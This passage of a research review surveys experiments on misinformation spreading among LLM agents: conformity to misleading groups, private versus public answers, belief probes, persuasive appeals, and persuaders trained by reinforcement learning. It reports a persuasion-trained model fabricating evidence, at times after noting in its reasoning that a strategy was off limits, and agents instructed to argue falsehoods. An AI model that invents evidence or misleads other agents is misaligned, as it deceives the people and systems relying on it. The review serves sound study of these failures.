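$$\sigma^{P} = \frac{|Q^{P}_{\text{wrong}} \cap Q^{B}_{\text{right}}|}{|Q^{B}_{\text{right}}|}$$

Here $Q^{B}_{\text{right}}$ is the set of questions that the agent answers correctly alone, and $Q^{P}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the set that it gets wrong in condition $P$. If an agent gets 100 questions right alone and then misses 27 of them after reading the group's messages, the rate is 27%. Unlike the 2024 adoption rate, this measure excludes questions that the agent got wrong alone, but it counts any wrong answer, including options that the group did not argue for. Xu and colleagues also don't report a rate for agents that simply answer the same question twice, so a shift of a few per cent could be ordinary variation.

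The table gives percentages for all 13 models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Errors alone | Shift, undifferentiated group, at once | Shift, undifferentiated group, from memory | Shift, group with roles, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.1 | 52.6 | 40.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
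| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 37.9 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8 | 40.3 | 34.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.2 | 53.3 | 21.5 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30.2 | 60.6 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.8 | 67.9 | 50.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.3 | 69.0 | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.5 | 67.0 | 47.7 | 68.7 |

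In a group, every model gave wrong answers to many questions it had answered correctly alone. Knowing a subject well did little to prevent this. On general-knowledge questions, the models got only 9.4% wrong alone, but the group without roles overturned 48.1% of their correct answers. Roles raised the rate in nine of the 13 models. Xu and colleagues name only DeepSeek as an exception, but their figures also show slightly lower rates with roles for Llama 3.3 70B and the two smaller Qwen3 models.

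Twelve of the 13 models lost fewer correct answers when they worked from memory. Xu and colleagues read this as false memories fading, and credit GPT-5 with strong self-correction. GPT-5's overall error rate was 13.6% from memory, compared with 17.6% before any group tried to mislead it. By the definitions above, it lost correct answers on about 2.4% of all questions and corrected earlier mistakes on about 6.5%. The baseline prompt asks only for an answer, while the memory step has the agent write out its thinking, so some of the recovery may come from a second attempt at the question.

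In contrast, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.7% to 85.1%. Its summaries may have kept the group's conclusion and dropped the doubts. Another possible cause is the prompt for the memory step, which, as printed in the appendix, still includes the instruction to write a misleading response. The example summaries read as if the agent had not received that instruction, but if it did, a small model that obeyed it would have written misleading notes and then followed them.

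Xu and colleagues also report answers from memory after a group with roles, but those figures are unusable because they contradict each other. For GPT-5, they give a shift rate of 1.7% and an error rate of 39.3%. GPT-5 originally got 17.6% of questions wrong. Even if it repeated all of those errors and lost 1.7% of its correct answers, its error rate would be only 19.0%. The figures for ten of the 13 models are impossible in the same way, and there is no explanation in the appendix. The other three conditions pass this check for every model.

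The effect of group size depended on whether the group had roles. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shift rate in the undifferentiated group rose from about 37% with one misleading participant to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. In the group with roles, the rate peaked at six participants, and with nine or more the agents made no more errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group arouses suspicion, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

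### Private answers and public ones

The agent in MANBENCH never has to speak in front of the group. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents write in a discussion with what they answer in private. Ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, and none, one or three of them have instructions to argue for a false answer. After every round, each ordinary agent also answers the question with the last five rounds in its input, and the others never see that answer.

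At the end, 0.6% of the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer with no source agent, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three, averaged over six models and three collections of questions. Here too, how much a model knew did not predict how well it resisted the false answer. Two models each knew the answers to 85% of the CounterFact questions beforehand, but with three source agents, one ended up with the false answer on 25% of those questions and the other on 80%.

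The agents endorsed the false answer in the chat much less often than they gave it privately. With three source agents present, the rates were 19.7% and 51.6% of turns. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message endorsed the claim 34% of the time, ignored it 37%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%. In a chat about the painter Jan van de Cappelle, for example, one agent privately gave his birthplace as Orchies instead of Amsterdam, but its message only remarked on the discrepancy and asked what might explain it. Most of these agents had given the false answer before the round began, so later messages in the same round do not explain the gap.

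This is the reverse of compliance, in which an agent agrees publicly and keeps its own view privately. Huang and colleagues note that earlier studies, including *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, mostly found compliance. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) also found signs of it, by looking inside the model. Ni and Zou used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model first has to work out "Spain". Scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". If the agent switched to the peers' answer, Ni and Zou checked whether its internal activity still contained the original middle step. Their tool converts the activity at a given layer into a ranking of the words the model is ready to produce.

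Three unanimous peers got 8% of agents to switch answers in one small Qwen model, 25% in a Gemma model, 39% in a larger Qwen model and 90% in a Llama model. Among the agents that switched, the original middle step appeared in the top 100 words more often than an unrelated control did. The gap was 85 percentage points in the small Qwen model, 24 in Gemma, 22 in the larger Qwen model and 3 in Llama. Hiding the agent's own earlier answer raised the Llama gap to 25 points. It also changed how often agents switched, from 8% to 89% in the small Qwen model. Agreement rates may therefore differ considerably depending on whether a system shows agents their previous answers.

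The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments differed in two ways. Ni and Zou's agents had to state an answer, while those in the open discussion could avoid the subject. The false answer also came from every peer in one experiment and from at most three of ten agents in the other. Huang and colleagues point out that in people, majorities tend to produce public agreement, while minorities do more to change private judgment. No experiment has yet varied only the share of agents giving the false answer to see whether it explains the difference.

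Conformity is a shift towards a group's answer. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where a person treats the others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, where the person wants to fit in. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found that four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. Public voting adds no evidence, so this suggests something like normative conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger effects in its informational setting. The models it tested moved readily towards answers close to their own and hardly at all towards distant ones, and ten other participants often had no more effect than five.

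*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that the human participants in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment gave the group's wrong answer in about 32% of critical trials. Rates for language models vary so widely on either side of that figure that an average across models would mean little.

### Whether actions follow

Geng and colleagues measured models' stated beliefs and actions before and after debates, persuasion, reading and research. In debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often (40.0%) than its stated position (24.9%). When another model tried to persuade them, their stated positions changed early, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

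Actions do change, but these averages don't show whether the same conversations changed both the answer and the action. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the results don't show agents acting on a false fact. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a cleaner method, which asks for the belief and the decision in separate contexts so that the model can't match one to the other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a single number for the strength of a belief should predict all of the model's related answers and choices. Such a test of a claim like Lofton's sport would have to include the chat in each context and vary only the task.

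### Do agents acquire false beliefs?

The argument that they do has four steps.

1. Before the conversation, the agent gives the true answer, so it has the relevant knowledge.
2. After the conversation, it gives the false answer, even in private and when the question asks for its own view.
3. It relies on the false answer in further reasoning and action.
4. A state that behaves in this way does the work that beliefs do in people, and that is enough to call it a belief.

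One objection is that the answers depend too much on the prompt to count as beliefs. In the 2024 experiment, rewording the questions sometimes made adoption much rarer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, hold that a belief should survive a rewording that keeps the meaning, but add that such coherence comes in degrees and that people are not perfectly coherent either. On this view, the 2024 results show fewer or weaker beliefs than the headline rates suggest, but they do not rule beliefs out.

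Another objection is that when the input is mostly a discussion, the agent may only be answering from that discussion because it takes that to be its task. Huang and colleagues tested this by putting new questions to the same agents at the same point. When they asked for the agent's own answer, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false and 9.1% became true. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so the agents were not just staying consistent with themselves. The agents also distinguished their own view from the group's, since in 13.7% of cases an agent gave the true answer as its own while reporting that the group had settled on the false one.

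This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it cannot remove the objection completely. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A model can use everything in its input, so a request for its own view is one more piece of context, and no prompt can avoid this.

The agent might also be playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to see whether the models' internal signs of truth changed. Training a Llama model on examples of a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised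 the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Prompts alone changed what the models wrote but had little effect on the internal signs.

The comparison is weaker for ordinary agents in a group chat, because they aren't told to play someone who thinks Lofton was a footballer. Still, a model may continue the transcript as an agreeable participant would, and the prompted characters show that a model can give fluent, consistent answers while its internal signs of truth stay almost unchanged.

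Some critics deny that a language model could have beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan, for example, argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, and so has no notion of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also defend the view that language models represent the world. I find the reply convincing, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann write that whether models do have them is largely an empirical question.

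Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that recognised true scientific statements about 80% of the time. But similar probes did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and training them on other negations raised their accuracy to only 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training examples.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for a belief-like state inside a model. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used to produce the model's output. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied all four and found strong results for accuracy and use, and moderate coherence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), however, found that several detectors worked well on models instructed to lie, but the ones that read internal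 activity or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to hide what they believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about model beliefs.

These tests mostly concern what a model learned in training. A claim picked up from other agents may replace the old answer inside the model or exist alongside it. Ni and Zou come closest to showing which happens. In agents that had switched to their peers' answer, they found traces of both the middle step behind the original answer and the one behind the peers' answer, although they did not check whether both occurred in the same agent. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the original step sometimes brought the original answer back, in up to 41% of cases for the smaller model, against 8% for an unrelated control. This did not work in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou claim only that the information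 behind the first answer was still there, not that the agents still believed that answer.

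## What persuasive framing adds to a false claim

An agent that adopted the group's claim in MANBENCH may have been swayed by the arguments it read or by the claim alone. The 2024 evidence test suggested that the bare claim often accounts for most of the effect. In many later experiments, one model argues for a falsehood to another. The arguments add to the effect of the claim when the model reading them is fairly strong, but much of that addition may come from the length of the message.

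### Persuading, informing, instructing and outvoting

To persuade an agent is to get it to accept something by giving it apparent reasons. Suppose one agent wants another to answer that Kenny Lofton played football. It can try to persuade the other agent by adding something that makes the claim more credible, such as an invented match report. It can also inform the other agent by stating the claim without support, or repeat the claim, which adds no new reason. If it instructs the other agent to answer "football", that agent can comply without accepting the claim. And if enough agents say "football", they can make the group's answer wrong by outvoting an agent that still says "baseball".

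Persuasion is hard to separate from outvoting, because an agent may treat the number of others who agree as evidence. Telling an agent that "everyone here agrees" is persuasion, even if nobody has voted.

Experimenters mostly define persuasion by its result. In Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, agent B first gives an answer $y_B$. It then reads a message from agent A in favour of a different answer, $y_A$, and answers again with $\hat{y}$. The persuasion rate over a set $S$ of such cases is the share in which B ends up with A's answer:

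$$PR = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_{A,i}\}$$

This measure counts persuasion as successful only when the listener gives the target answer, whereas the reality shift rate in MANBENCH also counts cases where the listener gets confused and picks a third answer. But a bare assertion that produces the target answer also counts as persuasion, so isolating the effect of framing requires comparing persuasively framed messages with bare assertions.

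### Kinds of appeal and how to isolate them

The experiments draw on a fairly stable list of appeals, many of them from research on how people persuade one another.

| Appeal | What it might look like for the claim about Lofton |
|---|---|
| Evidence | "The 1995 league register lists him as a wide receiver." |
| Logic | "He was famous for speed and catching, which is what a receiver needs." |
| Authority | "The Hall of Fame has confirmed it." |
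| Credibility of the speaker | "I reported on his games for twenty years." |
| Emotion | "His old teammates would be hurt to hear you deny it." |
| Social proof | "Everyone else in this chat already agrees." |

The cleanest test of one appeal would keep the false claim $o^*$ fixed and compare two messages of equal length that state it equally often. One contains the appeal and the other contains irrelevant filler:

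$$\Delta_{\text{appeal}} = \Pr(\hat{y} = o^* \mid \text{claim} + \text{appeal}) - \Pr(\hat{y} = o^* \mid \text{claim} + \text{filler})$$

It would also help to test the claim with nothing added, and to ask the same question again without any message, because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Published experiments have each covered part of this design.

### Models that argue for a falsehood

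Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2024) established the basic experiment in *The Earth is Flat because...* A scripted persuader argued for a false answer over several turns, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and the experimenters checked the listener's answer after each turn. Models gave up correct answers to quite simple factual questions. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) moved the persuader into a debate, where one of several agents argued for a wrong answer. They concluded that a model's influence on the others depended partly on how persuasive it was. Kraidia and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of debate in *Scientific Reports*. A fall in a debating group's accuracy is harder to interpret than a changed answer in a two-party conversation, because in a group the adversary also has a vote and the other agents may copy one another.

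Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had seven models argue with one another in pairs. The listener rated its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), before and after the conversation. For factual falsehoods, Bozdag and colleagues used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and the persuader argued for a wrong answer to each. They scored the change from the first rating $s_0$ to the last rating $s_t$ as a share of the largest possible change:

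$$NCA = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_t - s_0}{5 - s_0} & \text{if } s_t \ge s_0 \text{ and } s_0 \ne 5 \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_t - s_0}{s_0 - 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A listener that moves from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, while one that moves from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as one that moves from 1 to 5. Bozdag and colleagues intend this, since they count strengthening an existing view as persuasion. But a high average score doesn't necessarily mean that many agents gave up a true answer. Also, one of their printed examples of an "incorrect" claim, that veins look blue because of how blue and red light penetrate human tissue, is roughly the accepted explanation.

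GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally good persuaders, and both did around 30% better than Claude 3 Haiku. But as a listener, GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims than Llama. Zhao and colleagues similarly found, with a different set of models, that weaker listeners were clearly easier to persuade, while a more capable persuader made little difference. The spread of a false claim may therefore depend more on which models receive it than on how capable its source is.

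### Appeals compared with bare repetition

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, made the most direct comparison of false claims with and without a persuasive appeal. They took multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and safety (SALAD-Bench), and had GPT-4o-mini pick the most plausible wrong option for each. A model that first answered correctly then received three misleading messages in a row, each presenting that wrong option as the correct answer. Six of the seven conditions added an appeal after this claim, and the seventh used the claim alone.

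Under this pressure, GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, so it lost 51% of its correct answers and kept 49%. Tan and colleagues write at one point that it kept its correct stance in only 27.3% of cases, but that headline figure is a share of all questions, including the 44% that GPT-4o got wrong before anyone tried to mislead it. Losing 51% is still a bad result, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 97%. On the safety questions, GPT-4o lost only 12% of its correct answers, while Llama lost 94%.

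The table gives the percentage of correct answers that models had lost after three messages, averaged over both sets of questions.

| Message | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Seven small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim, repeated | 32.2 | 76.0 |
| Claim with logic | 40.3 | 73.4 |
| Claim with evidence | 40.9 | 74.0 |
| Claim with institutional authority | 40.2 | 76.0 |
| Claim with expert endorsement | 38.3 | 74.6 |
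| Claim with positive emotion | 34.1 | 65.8 |
| Claim with negative emotion | 34.7 | 65.9 |

A bare claim overturned 32% of the two OpenAI models' correct answers, and adding evidence raised that share by about nine points. For the open models, no appeal overturned more correct answers than repetition did, and emotional appeals reduced the share overturned by ten points. One reason may be that repetition left little room for any further effect. The models may also have treated the emotional appeals as irrelevant, or the appeals may have distracted them from the claim.

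Tan and colleagues did not match the messages for length. The bare claim was one sentence and the others were longer, so the nine points include any effect of length itself. Extra length can't always make a message more effective, or the open models would also have lost more answers to the longer messages.

They also tested messages in favour of the correct answer when a model had started with a wrong one. Evidence raised the OpenAI models' acceptance of these corrections by 7.7 points compared with repetition, close to the 8.7 points that invented evidence added for falsehoods. Responding to evidence therefore does little to protect an agent from false claims if it can't tell good evidence from bad.

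### Who speaks, and what the listener is told about itself

Huang, Kwak and An organised their experiment around a 1960 model that divides communication into source, message, channel and receiver. They used yes-or-no questions on general facts, medicine and hate speech. Their baseline followed the 2024 procedure of Rongwu Xu and colleagues, with its four kinds of appeal, and they added one change at a time. For the source, they appended a note that the speaker was "one of us" or held a supervisory role. For the message, GPT-4o rewrote the appeals to be more polite or to include statistics. For the receiver, a system prompt gave the listener a trait such as low self-esteem or a tendency to confirm what it already thinks. They did not vary the channel, so their results don't show whether an agent accepts a claim more readily from a web page than from a colleague.

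The supervisor note had the most consistent effect. It made GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen models less robust on all three sets of questions. Robustness is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model abandoned a correct answer. On general facts, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 45.3 to 31.6. Mistral 7B became more robust on all three sets, and its score on general facts rose from 8.9 to 27.4. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, abandoned so many correct answers in the baseline that the note could hardly lower its score. The "one of us" note made models less robust in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

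These source notes come close to the clean comparison because they leave the argument unchanged. They also resemble the labels in real multi-agent systems, where developers often designate one agent as a manager or a reviewer. These results suggest that such a label may make a false claim more persuasive even when the argument is no better.

Adding statistics made models *more* robust in 11 of the 18 combinations. Statistics did help the persuader against GPT-4o-mini, especially on medical questions, where the model's robustness fell from 42.9 to 28.2. In a human check of the messages, some statistics turned out to contradict each other, so better-made statistics might have been more persuasive.

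Giving GPT-4o-mini low self-esteem in its system prompt reduced its robustness by 18 to 20 points on all three sets, more than any change to the source or the message. The other models reacted less, or in no consistent direction. A developer who writes a timid or deferential character for an agent might therefore make it much easier to mislead, even without changing anything related to facts.

Results are even less consistent when persuaders have more appeals to choose from. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of false facts as the 2024 group chat. Without instructions on strategy, the persuaders mostly repeated the claim, and even the best of the four models rarely got above a 50% success rate. Telling them to use one of eleven strategies often helped, but no strategy worked best on every subject. Framing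 a claim as scarce information raised success by 15% in the test with Llama 3.1 8B, while fluent, easily read wording worked well on GPT-4o.

In two of their examples with GPT-4o, the style of persuasion that worked depended on the claim. The model accepted that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris instead of Munich when the message appealed to a scholar and a research institute, but not when it listed many loose arguments. The reverse was true for the claim that the Royal Society of British Artists had declared its language to be Thai. Two cases prove little, and it's easy to make up a reason for either result afterwards, but they make it doubtful that a monitor could catch persuasive falsehoods by looking for a single style.

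### Length and visible reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually keep this text private, but they can pass it on to other agents. Zhao and colleagues found that showing the listener the persuader's reasoning raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 points on factual questions the listener had already answered correctly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that reasons persuade, by replacing the reasoning with other text, usually of the same length.

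| Text sent along with the persuader's answer | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 |
| Random tokens (word fragments) | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4 |

Padding produced 16 of the 19.5 points that the real reasoning added. At equal length, the content of the reasoning was therefore worth only about 3.5 points more than padding, and less than repeating the conclusion. Content still mattered, since substituting another model's reasoning did worse than sending nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute that result to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The substituted text may also have argued for a different answer, which would have made the message contradict itself.

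This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing framings at equal length. But it concerns reasoning, and an invented citation or an appeal to authority might persuade more than padding does. It also makes it more plausible that length explains part of the 2024 result, in which training an agent to write long, evidence-rich answers greatly increased adoption in Vicuna. In a separate test that varied the maximum length of the persuader's message, longer messages usually persuaded more, with some exceptions and diminishing returns.

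Letting the persuader reason before writing, out of the listener's view, gave it no reliable advantage. Averaged over listeners, this hidden reasoning changed the persuasion rate by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3 32B and +1.7 for a small Hunyuan model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning first leads a model to write messages with conflicting content. That would make sense when the claim is false, because a persuader that works through the question may keep arriving at the right answer.

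Thinking lowered the rate at which listeners were persuaded by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its reasoning private, and by 10.4 points when the persuader showed it. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step helped only slightly. So reasoning helps both sides, but the persuader's benefit depends on the listener reading its reasoning. A system in which agents think privately and share only short conclusions would keep most of the protection and avoid most of the risk, though each agent would have less of the others' reasoning to check.

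To find out why this happens, Zhao and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text, in one small Qwen model. In the last layer they examined, each token of the persuader's conclusion received about twenty times as much attention as each token of its explanation. When they masked the conclusion, the model stopped giving the false answer. But masking it also removes the statement of which answer the persuader is arguing for, so even a model that had weighed the reasons carefully would probably have stopped giving that answer.

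### Whether people respond to the same cues

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful reply, and asked eight models to judge each reply as if they were the original poster. The models got 41% to 46% of these judgments wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but its agreement with people was still slight after correcting for chance. The models agreed far more with one another than with people.

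Length was the strongest cue for both people and models, and longer replies persuaded them to a similar degree. Replies that contained links also persuaded both. A preference for length is therefore not unique to language models, although longer replies by human writers usually have more substance.

People and models responded differently to other cues. People favoured replies that brought in something new, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the words of the original post. Confident wording helped a little with people but made no measurable difference to the models. This seems at odds with the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that confident phrases draw a model's attention, though the two groups measured different things. Purely emotional replies changed the view of 42% of people, compared with an average of 24% for the eight models, but only about 60 of the roughly 6,000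 replies were purely emotional. Tan and colleagues also found that emotional appeals were weak, using a quite different method, which makes the result more believable. Replies that relied on the writer's experience or on authoritative sources persuaded models more often than people, whatever other appeals accompanied them.

This suggests that a false claim may spread more easily between agents if it is long, on topic and unemotional, with sources attached, a style that people might find dull. People reading such an exchange may not be good at spotting the messages that persuaded the agents. However, the forum's discussions are about opinions, and most replies are honest attempts to persuade, so models and people may not differ in the same way over false facts.

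When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether a reply would change the poster's mind, all eight became more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change in 8.6% of all judgments, down from 37.6%. An agent that only watches an exchange may therefore judge an argument quite differently from the agent to whom the argument is addressed.

### Training a persuader on results

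The persuaders so far worked from prompts or a fixed script. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's many attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, can produce stronger ones. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) report that models easily give up correct beliefs when another model has learned to persuade them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader by scoring each turn with a probe of the listener's internal belief state. The persuader also worked on models not used in its training.

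In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined how training a model to persuade affects its honesty. They used a collection of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. Because the list is fixed, an auditing model can check whether each piece of evidence the prosecutor cites is on it.

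The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, $\mu_3$ is its probability after the third round, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for correct formatting. No term rewards or punishes lying, and nobody told the prosecutor to invent anything.

A Qwen model with four billion parameters became more persuasive during training and also fabricated more claims. With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10%, it raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same period, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model fabricated claims in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a stubborn one. This behavior carried over to conversations about selling a house and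 about nutrition, which were not part of the training.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to see what the reward favoured, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. The strategies most closely associated with conviction included fabrication, distortion of real evidence and pressure on the juror to update its belief, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. Training on the result alone does not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, so the model can settle on whichever it finds first. These findings are correlations, and the same Qwen model served as both juror and auditor, so any quirk of that model could affect both measurements.

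Subtracting a penalty for each misleading strategy cut the use of these strategies by more than half, but also made the gains in persuasion much smaller. Telling the model which strategies to avoid had little lasting effect. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was off limits but used it anyway.

This matters even for systems in which nobody intends to deceive. A developer who trains an agent to close sales or win over colleagues also rewards it for changing someone else's mind. Such an agent could make false claims and invent evidence to support them.

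### Advocates who hold the claim and advocates who do not

A source agent with an altered weight matrix may not be lying when it repeats the implanted fact, unlike a prosecutor that knowingly invents evidence. To the extent that it holds the fact at all, it is passing on what it holds, just as an ordinary agent does when it relays a claim it has adopted. Persuasion experiments mostly use advocates more like the prosecutor, models instructed to defend a claim they would reject if asked.

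Agents may be more persuasive when they believe the claim they are arguing for. Bozdag and colleagues found that persuaders did better the more strongly they agreed with the claim. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reached the same conclusion on subjective questions, using debaters whose opinions had been measured beforehand. If this also holds for implanted facts, then experiments that instruct a model to argue for a falsehood understate the danger from an agent that has the falsehood in its weights.

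A simpler explanation, though, is that models trained on similar text tend to agree about which claims are plausible, so the listener probably already half accepts a claim that the persuader accepts. There may also be better arguments for such a claim. The advantage would then come from the claim itself, and the persuader's conviction would add nothing. A fair test would have two agents argue for the same claim, Lofton's football career, to the same listeners. One would argue for it because its weights had been edited, and the other, an unedited copy, because it was instructed to. The 2024 experiment contained only the edited agent, which often dropped its claim when the others disagreed, as an instructed agent might not.

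It is also hard to tell which advocates are sincere. Wei and colleagues took claims that their prosecutor models had fabricated and asked the same models whether each was a true fact about the case. In one trial, about the killing of a man the defendant had mistaken for a ghost, the prosecutor invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The models often failed to recognise such fabrications. They failed more often after training, even though the later fabrications were more blatant, and more often when asked mid-trial than when asked separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination. The mid-trial answers are weaker evidence, because a model that answers "true" may just be playing its role as prosecutor.

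Wei and colleagues gave some of the models extra training in detecting fabrications, until they identified invented claims almost perfectly. Those models still used misleading strategies about as often as before.

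## Whether false claims need persuasion to spread

Almost all experiments on persuasion include a model trained or instructed to argue for the falsehood, so they cannot show whether the claim would have spread without an advocate. Becker and colleagues ran debates in which all the agents had the same instructions and none was told to persuade or deceive. The only difference between the agents was that some had read a misleading passage.

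### What a misleading passage does to a single agent

Becker and colleagues took 1,142 questions from their three collections. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement that should lead a reader to a wrong answer without stating that answer. The model then rewrote each statement eight times, once with no set style and once each in the style of clickbait, hoax, rumour, satire, propaganda, framing and conspiracy theory. With the plain versions, this made 10,278 passages.

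Before running any debates, they gave the passages to single agents running on Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, all open-weight models. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection. Neutral filler, an unrelated Wikipedia passage and a false passage written for another question each changed accuracy by at most six points, except that GLM lost 19 points on moral questions when it read the unrelated false passage. Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless padding made a wrong answer much more persuasive, but the filler here did not accompany a wrong answer.

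Style made little difference. Compared with the plain statement, the eight styles multiplied the odds of an error (the number of wrong answers for each right one) by between 0.67 and 1.28. If the plain statement produced errors half the time, the weakest style would produce them 40% of the time and the strongest 56%. That six-point increase is similar to the nine points Tan and colleagues measured when they added evidence to a bare claim. But even the plain statement gives the agent a reason to answer wrongly, so this comparison shows only how much it matters how a reason is presented.

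Which model wrote the passages mattered more. On WinoGrande, Llama's plain statements lowered the three models' scores by 17 to 29 points. Those by GLM and GPT-OSS lowered them by about 33 to 50 points, although they were shorter on average. Two judge models also classified many more of the GLM and GPT-OSS statements as contradicting the right answer and supporting the wrong one. How directly a passage supports the wrong answer therefore seems to matter more than its length or tone.

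Many of the Llama passages were poor at misleading anyone. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passages were meant to suggest Laos, whose code is 856. The "hoax" version mentions that people confuse the two, then correctly explains that 855 belongs to another country. Becker and colleagues therefore ran their main debates only on questions where both judges had confirmed that the plain statement was misleading: 98 factual questions, 114 moral ones and 183 from WinoGrande. On the moral questions, these statements lowered single agents' scores by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 for the rest. The debates thus show what happens with unusually effective machine-written falsehoods. The judges, GLM and GPT-OSS, also took part in the debates. When only a model other than the one being tested did the judging, GLM was still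 the most susceptible model and Llama the least.

### Dilution

A group can look resistant to a falsehood simply because most of its members never read it. Suppose that uninformed agents answer correctly with probability $p = 0.8$ and misinformed ones with probability $q = 0.3$. Three agents answer independently, and the majority decides. If one of them is misinformed, the chance of a correct result is

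$$P = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q = 0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.3 \approx 0.74$$

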